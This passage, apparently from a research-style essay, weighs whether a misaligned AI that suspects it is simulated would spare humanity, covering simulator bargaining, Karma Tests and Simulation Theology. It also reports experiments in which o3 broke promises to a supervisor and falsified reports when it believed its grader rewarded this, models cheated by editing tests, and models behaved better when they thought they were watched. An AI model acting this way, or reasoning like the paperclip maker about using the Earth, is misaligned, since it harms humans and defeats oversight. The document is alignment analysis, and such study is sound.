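Hostile simulators have left no comparable record, but that is weak evidence that they don't exist. A spiteful alien in another universe could not post on a human forum, so the AI would see nothing from it whether or not it existed. The AI's best evidence about victorious AIs may be its own goals, since some of those AIs would resemble it.

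The promises can therefore raise *f* more easily than they can lower *h* directly. But credences cannot add up to more than one, so a higher *f* leaves less room for *h*. If *b* stays at 0.5 and the promises raise *f* to 0.28, then *h* can be at most 0.22, and mercy has an expected gain of at least 0.1 planets. The AI should then spare the humans under every rule discussed above. The same is true for any *f* above 0.275, which is 55 percent of the AI's credence in being simulated (author's arithmetic).

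One objection is that the promises may be part of the simulation. If the AI is simulated, it has read only what its simulator allowed. A hostile simulator that copied human history accurately would copy the promises too.

Suppose the AI starts with even odds between a friendly and a hostile simulator. If such promises appear three times as often in friendly simulations, reading one should move the odds to three to one in favor of a friendly simulator. If they appear equally often in both, the odds should stay even (author's example). The AI may therefore learn nothing from the promises about which simulation it is in.

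An AI could still infer what successful humans would want if its own world resembles the one outside. The critic in the solar-collector debate doubted this because simulators need not create minds the way their own minds arose. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation therefore becomes less certain who its real creators are.

There are two replies to this (author's reasoning). First, an AI that distrusts the promises for this reason should also distrust what it has learned about physics and computers, which was its reason for thinking simulations were likely. Second, a simulator that wants to influence AIs in base reality has to make its simulation look like base reality. If simulated humans promise rewards but real ones never do, a real AI can tell that it isn't in the simulation. Both replies are weaker against a simulator with some other purpose, such as entertainment, because it doesn't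 need to copy base reality.

Another way to break the symmetry is to train an AI to believe in a particular kind of simulator. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, accepts that believing you live in a simulation does not by itself make you kinder. He cites Robin Hanson's argument that people who suspect they are simulated have reason to focus on the present, be more entertaining and worry less about others. Habdank thinks the effect of this belief depends on why someone built the simulation.

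Habdank therefore proposes a worldview, Simulation Theology, that specifies the simulation's purpose. In it, a being in base reality uses human lives to train a model of human intelligence, much as engineers use thousands of simulated robots to train the software for a real one. An AI cannot replace the humans, because the training uses only their experience. It also must not coerce them, because their choices would then give no information about how they would act freely. If humanity dies out, the simulation becomes useless to its maker, who may shut it down along with the AI.

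Habdank presents this as a hypothesis to test, not as a claim about reality. As a reply to the many-gods objection, it assumes that this simulator is more likely than the others, which is what the AI would need evidence for. Habdank also concedes that the most misaligned systems may be the least willing to accept the worldview. Because the worldview offers the AI only continued existence, it would have little influence on a paperclip maker that cared more about paperclips than about its own survival.

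### Waiting to learn more

An AI that does not know what its simulators want might prefer to investigate before deciding. Suppose that *h* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, and that the AI can find out which without giving anything up. It would spare the humans in the first case and ignore them in the second, for an average of 2.75 planets. Without the information, its best option is to ignore the humans, for an average of 2.25 planets. The information is therefore worth half a planet on average (author's arithmetic).

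Matolcsi's terms remove this advantage, because an AI that investigates before it commits loses its reward. It then does best by ignoring the humans in both cases, and its average falls back to 2.25 planets, no better than if it had refused the offer immediately.

However, the terms seem to allow some reflection. Matolcsi wants the AI to read his post and think about who might be simulating it, so it can presumably weigh the evidence it already has. But it cannot make itself much smarter or better informed before it commits.

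The range of credences matters more for the young AI than for a person who is unsure about a charity. The person can put off donating until better research is available, but the AI has to make a permanent commitment when it knows least about its simulators.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The AI would face less uncertainty if it could ignore very unlikely simulators. Jordan defends something similar for gods when he compares the purple-slipper god to a coin that lands on its edge. As Pasternack explains, Jordan thinks a person's degree of conviction may reasonably differ from the objective probability. A mathematical conjecture such as Goldbach's is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its objective probability is one or zero, but a mathematician can reasonably be only fairly confident in it.

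An AI that ignored every probability below one in a million would reject the argument that even a tiny chance of a test justifies leaving a gap in its solar collectors. The rule would not affect the examples above, where the credence in friendly simulators is 0.2. Turchin's minimum estimate of 0.005 for a test of violence is also far above the cut-off.

The result can also depend on how the AI groups its simulators. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.02 to human descendants who reward mercy and 0.0005 to each of 40 kinds of hostile simulator, which also add up to 0.02. If it ignores every credence below 0.001, only the human descendants remain. With a reward of 1,000 planets, mercy then appears to have an expected gain of 19.5 planets, but when the AI counts every simulator, mercy has an expected loss of half a planet (author's example). The AI should therefore add up the credences of all the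 simulators that reward the same conduct before it decides whether any are too unlikely to matter.

### Experiments on actual AI systems

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 examine how language models respond to beliefs about who is judging them. Habdank summarizes stress tests of 16 models in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. He also describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which models took fewer covert actions when they were aware they were being evaluated.

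In July 2026, researchers at the same two organizations published a more direct study of beliefs about rewards, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). It examined whether models do what they think their grader rewards, even when they believe their users or developers want something else. A grader is an automated process that scores a model's output.

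The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training the models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and news articles. The documents described what the grader and another party wanted, but not how AI models behaved. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy used a given style. The model was following the grader if it used the style much more often when taught that the grader preferred it.

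The researchers needed the second party because models tended to attribute one party's wishes to others. In an early trial, a model that had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. An AI that learned what one simulator wanted might similarly infer that the others wanted the same thing.

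The researchers also tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the opposite. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise. Both came from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training.

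| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

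These results suggest that beliefs about rewards can strongly influence what some models do, and simulation deterrence depends on that influence. But the late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and usually broke it when it believed the opposite, so a belief in hostile simulators might influence an AI just as strongly as a belief in friendly ones.

The experiments differ greatly from the decision a young AI would face. The documents described exactly what each party wanted, whereas the AI would have to work out who its simulators were and what they would reward. The grader was familiar to the models from training, while a simulator is hypothetical. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and no model had to weigh a small chance of a large reward against a certain loss. Højmark and colleagues add that the trend during training comes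 from a single run, and that more capable models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

The study also did not distinguish between models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to achieve something else. A paperclip maker would be the second kind, because it would please its simulators only to get more planets.

The researchers used training documents instead of prompts partly because a model may not believe what it reads in a prompt. Models do sometimes act on what they read there. In an example from the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. In other examples, models recognized the conflict as a test and did what the users or developers wanted. A young AI might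 be equally suspicious of a forum post that promises it ten planets.

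## Whether simulators would bargain instead of competing

Simulators powerful enough to predict one another might agree on a common policy instead of rewarding AIs for opposite conduct. That would weaken the many-gods objection, because an AI would have less need to tell friendly simulators from hostile ones if they all rewarded the same conduct.

### How distant parties could agree

The parties to such an agreement might live in different universes and never exchange a message. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested in 1983 how people who can't communicate could still cooperate. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a version of Hofstadter's game in which 20 people each receive a letter and must answer C or D. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who answers D receives $5.

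Answering D pays a participant more whatever the others do. But each participant gets $38 if they all answer C and only $5 if they all answer D. Participants who know they all think alike can expect the others to choose as they do, which is a reason to answer C. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe, or set of universes, large enough to contain many civilizations that reason in similar ways. For simulators, it would work roughly as follows:

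1. Each party works out which other powerful parties probably exist and what they want, either from theory or by simulating them.
2. It recognizes that the others are doing the same, and that many of them reason as it does.
3. It asks what would happen if all of them followed a given policy, and chooses the policy that best serves their combined goals.
4. It carries out its part in the region it controls and expects the others to do the same in theirs.

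Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximize the same weighted sum of all the parties' goals to get the full benefit. If each party gave extra weight to its own goals, they could all still gain by trading further. He has no formal proof of this, and many of his arguments assume that the parties' choices match perfectly. If two parties have only an 80 percent chance of choosing alike, each should cooperate only if the other's help is worth more to it than five-thirds of what it gives up by cooperating.

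Forum commenters reworked Nelson's original proposal in a similar way. One of them had objected that a rogue AI, before it first looked at the outside world, could rewrite itself so that it couldn't understand Nelson's threat. In the reworked version, nobody has to move first. Friendly AIs from some possible futures and rogue AIs from others all simulate one another and cooperate. An AI that made itself unable to understand the offer would only exclude itself from the trade (author's reasoning). The commenter who described this version was unsure whether the world works this way.

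### What each side gains

Suppose a friendly simulator values the survival of the humans in base reality as much as 20 planets, and a hostile simulator values their deaths as much as 12. Each uses ten planets to try to influence the AI. The AI has a credence of 0.2 in each simulator and 0.5 in base reality, so the two offers cancel out, and it destroys the humans to use the Earth.

The table shows how each simulator does under three arrangements, measured in planets (author's example).

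| Arrangement | Friendly simulator | Hostile simulator | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | −10 | +2 | killed |
| Both withdraw | 0 | +12 | killed |
| Both reward mercy, and the friendly simulator compensates the hostile one | +2 | +14 | spared |

In the bottom row, each simulator offers the AI two planets for mercy, and the friendly simulator also devotes 16 planets to something else that the hostile one wants. The AI now has a credence of 0.4 in simulators that reward mercy, so it expects to gain 0.3 planets by sparing the humans.

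Both simulators do better by withdrawing than by competing, but withdrawal doesn't help the humans. Oesterheld recommends this kind of truce when the parties are evenly divided on an issue. He quotes Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control should redirect some of their spending to a cause they both support.

The bottom row is possible only because the friendly simulator cares more about the outcome than the hostile one does. If the friendly simulator valued the humans' survival at 12 planets and the hostile one valued their deaths at 20, the two would do best if both withdrew. So an agreement can replace many gods with one, but that god may not be friendly.

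Bargaining among simulators would help deterrence, because they don't need to reward an AI for destroying humans if nobody is rewarding it for sparing them. A united group would usually either reward mercy or offer nothing. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.4 that such a group is simulating it and 0.5 that it is in base reality, and that the reward for mercy is ten planets. Sparing the humans is then worthwhile if the chance that the group rewards mercy is above 12.5 percent. If the simulators instead made separate and opposite offers of ten planets, the AI would have to assign more than 56 percent of that 0.4 to the friendly ones (author's arithmetic). The advantage disappears if the group wants something the AI would not otherwise do, such as turning the Earth into obelisks.

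If hostile simulators receive 16 planets for giving up their hostility, other simulators have a reason to become hostile or pretend to be. To avoid this, a friendly simulator would have to compensate only those that would have wanted the humans dead even without the prospect of compensation, and it might not be able to identify them.

### Combining many goals into one

Scott Alexander took the idea of a merger to its limit in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). He published the essay when Passover and April Fools' Day coincided, and jokingly explained that Jewish tradition allows laypeople to speculate about God only on Passover, while atheist tradition allows it only on April Fools' Day, when they can say they weren't serious.

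The argument behind the joke starts with two AIs that meet in space, one wanting paperclips and the other thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight, they could instead rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Neither would risk destruction, and the combined AI could use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

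Alexander imagines superintelligences in different universes bargaining by prediction alone, until they all merge into one being that maximizes all their values. On a utilitarian view, he says, its goal would be the same as the moral law. He concludes that there is an all-powerful being that watches everything on Earth and cares whether people behave well.

Alexander assumes that every superintelligence would gain by joining the bargain, but this depends on how much weight each one's preferences receive. Oesterheld gives the example of a millionaire and a beggar deciding whether to give their preferences equal weight. The millionaire would spend half his resources on the beggar's wishes and get little in return, so he has no reason to agree. If weight depends on what each party contributes, the powerful have a reason to join, but humans who have lost control of their planet would receive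 almost no weight.

To justify giving the weak more weight, Alexander uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin, it lands heads, and he asks you for $5. If it had landed tails, he would have given you a million dollars, but only if he predicted that you would pay on heads. Before the toss, anyone would want to be the kind of person who pays. Powerful AIs might likewise give weak ones extra weight because they could have been weak themselves. The argument works only for AIs that follow something like updateless decision theory, which has them keep the bargains they would have made before they knew how powerful they were.

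Noosphere89 (2022), a forum user, argues in *Logical Decision Theories* that an infinite multiverse contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many misaligned AIs, so the two sides have equal bargaining power and get half each. A commenter asked how anyone could divide an infinity among all the possible AIs and human futures, and proposed assigning each a measure, which could be unequal. The commenter's approach is more plausible, because if infinite numbers guaranteed equal shares, a group found on one planet in a trillion would have as much power as a group found on all the others (author's reasoning).

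Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, is more cautious about whether the powerful would unite. His "cosmic host" is the entity or group whose preferences dominate on the largest scale, and it could include simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, but its members could be in conflict, independent of one another or fully united. Even members in conflict might welcome a common norm, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

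A united host might not favor humans. Bostrom suggests that alignment failures in different civilizations might all produce AIs with the same goal. If such AIs make up most of the host, it may prefer that our AI be misaligned too. But if failures produce AIs with several competing, insatiable goals, the host may prefer human values, which are easier to satisfy. Most people, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100. A forum essay, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that Bostrom's framework relies on poorly supported assumptions about what AIs and aliens want and whether they would think alike.

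### A species with nothing to trade

Soares argues that agents who cooperate in this way do so only to get more of what they want. He starts from a puzzle in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the player to leave a thousand dollars in another. An agent that understands this connection leaves the thousand dollars. In Soares's variant, the predictor has filled the first box regardless of what the player will do, and the same agent takes both boxes.

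Humans who build a misaligned AI by accident are like this second predictor. They have already given the AI its chance to take over, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. It therefore gains nothing by being kind to them, and a paperclip maker gets more paperclips by using the Earth.

Soares allows one exception, in which an agent might cooperate even with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it because most of the parties it expects to meet would treat it worse for exploiting the rock. Those parties' wealth would matter more than their number, and he doubts that enough wealthy ones would care. But he was mainly discussing whether an AI would give humans half the universe, not a single planet.

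Oesterheld shows why powerful parties might care about how others treat the weak. In another of his games, participants stand in a long line without knowing their positions. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, but participants who think alike should all give, because each probably has someone behind them facing the same choice. Simulators and the people they simulate form a similar line, since simulators can do a lot for the simulated but get little back.

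The reasoning can fail if participants know their positions. The first person keeps the money because nobody is behind her. The second works this out and keeps his, and so on. A simulator that is sure nobody is simulating it is in the first person's position, but it would still help others if it followed updateless decision theory.

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes to solve the problem by making sure that no ruler can ever be certain that nobody is more powerful. Future humans would simulate rulers who believe that nobody anywhere could challenge them, and would edit the rulers' thoughts so that even mathematics and logic seemed to confirm it. A ruler who treated weaker beings kindly would receive resources in the outside world. A cruel one would receive less, but the simulators would not punish it harshly, because they might be in a test themselves.

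A misaligned AI could then never completely rule out a test, even if it had what looked like a proof that humans always lose. The proposal's defender thinks this remote possibility is enough to justify spending a billionth of the universe on kindness, which would be ten trillion of the 10<sup>22</sup> stars the defender estimates are within reach (author's arithmetic). A commenter replied that a civilization without an unsolved alignment problem would have no reason to run such tests. The defender answered that any conflict in which one side feared total defeat could provide a motive.

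Even if the powerful help those below them, they may not help everyone. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who does not reason superrationally, because the exclusion will never apply to them. He notes that this would exclude young children, most or all animals and the many philosophers who reject this way of reasoning. It might exclude most other people too. When Hofstadter tried a game like the one with the letters on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 chose D.

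Humans might still get protection because some members care about them. Alexander gives three reasons why his merged being would look after mortals. The most convincing is that altruistic species will have created some of its members. Another is that mortals may one day build a superintelligence that joins and wants its makers treated well, but this doesn't help humans whose only superintelligence is a paperclip maker. He also suggests that mortals could become provisional members by acting as the merged being wishes, but their reward might be to live on in a simulation after death, which would not protect them from being killed.

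Concern from a few members could be enough, because a weighted sum reflects how much each member has at stake. Suppose that members with a thousandth of the total weight value the humans' survival as much as 10,000 planets, and the rest see the Earth as one more planet. Mercy then adds ten planets to the weighted total and subtracts just under one (author's example). The result changes if hostile members have enough weight and care strongly enough to subtract more than nine others. Mercy also fits one of Oesterheld's rules of thumb, that a party should leave a resource to others if they value it highly and it is only mildly useful to that party.

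A member with diminishing returns loses little by giving up one planet once its goals are nearly satisfied, while a paperclip maker that values every planet equally needs full compensation. Soares is therefore right that humans who have lost everything can't bargain for their own protection. Whether others would bargain for it on their behalf depends on how much friendly simulators control and how much they care about those humans.

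### Whether a young AI would know the terms

Even if simulators reached an agreement, it could not influence an AI that didn't know its terms. Bostrom thinks humans know little about the host's norms and that a superintelligence would be better at working them out. But Matolcsi's plan requires the young AI to commit before it becomes much smarter. It would have to guess both what the members want and how they count votes. Bostrom's list of possible rules includes one vote per civilization and one vote per joule of available energy. Humans who had lost their planet might still have a vote under the first rule but would have almost none under the second.

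Matolcsi raised the same difficulty in a discussion of *Karma Tests*. He asked how an AI could know that it should protect humans rather than octopuses, or even rocks, since its simulators might be crystal people who hate to see rocks broken. The proposal's defender replied that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, because the universe has room for them all. The defender made an exception for agents who wanted humans to suffer, but expected evolution to make such agents rare.

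Matolcsi agreed that there was room for humans and mosquitoes, but thought there would not be enough if "existing agents" could also include things that are barely agents or do not exist yet. An AI that suspected its simulators of tampering with logic could not assume that they preferred simple rules, or that they had evolved at all. This is a serious problem for the Karma Tests, because the editing that keeps the AI from being certain it has won also makes it harder to work out what would earn a reward.

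Matolcsi would begin with parties that are easier to understand. The first deal would be among the human groups and misaligned AIs that won in branches that have split off since the release of ChatGPT. He thinks they would all recognize this group as a Schelling point, a choice that parties can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to make it. Once they had agreed, they could make deals with more distant groups. Under this plan, a young AI would need to understand only people much like its makers and AIs much like itself.

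A coalition of nearby simulators is more realistic than a pact among all superintelligences, but it is a weaker answer to the many-gods objection because distant simulators could still offer the AI something else. A universal agreement would remove those competing offers, but the young AI would have much more trouble guessing its terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which discusses Oesterheld's idea, says that every participant should still ideally pursue the same compromise, but that differences between participants make this messy in practice.

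The AI's ignorance might even help humans. Oesterheld points out that a party's goals have less influence on a decision when nobody is sure what they are, even if that party has a lot of weight. The AI would know human wishes far better than those of crystal people, though it could also infer something about the goals of victorious AIs from its own.

Matolcsi expects agreements to become harder to reach as the other parties become stranger. He said he had no idea how he could please whoever holds power in a world where two plus two is five.
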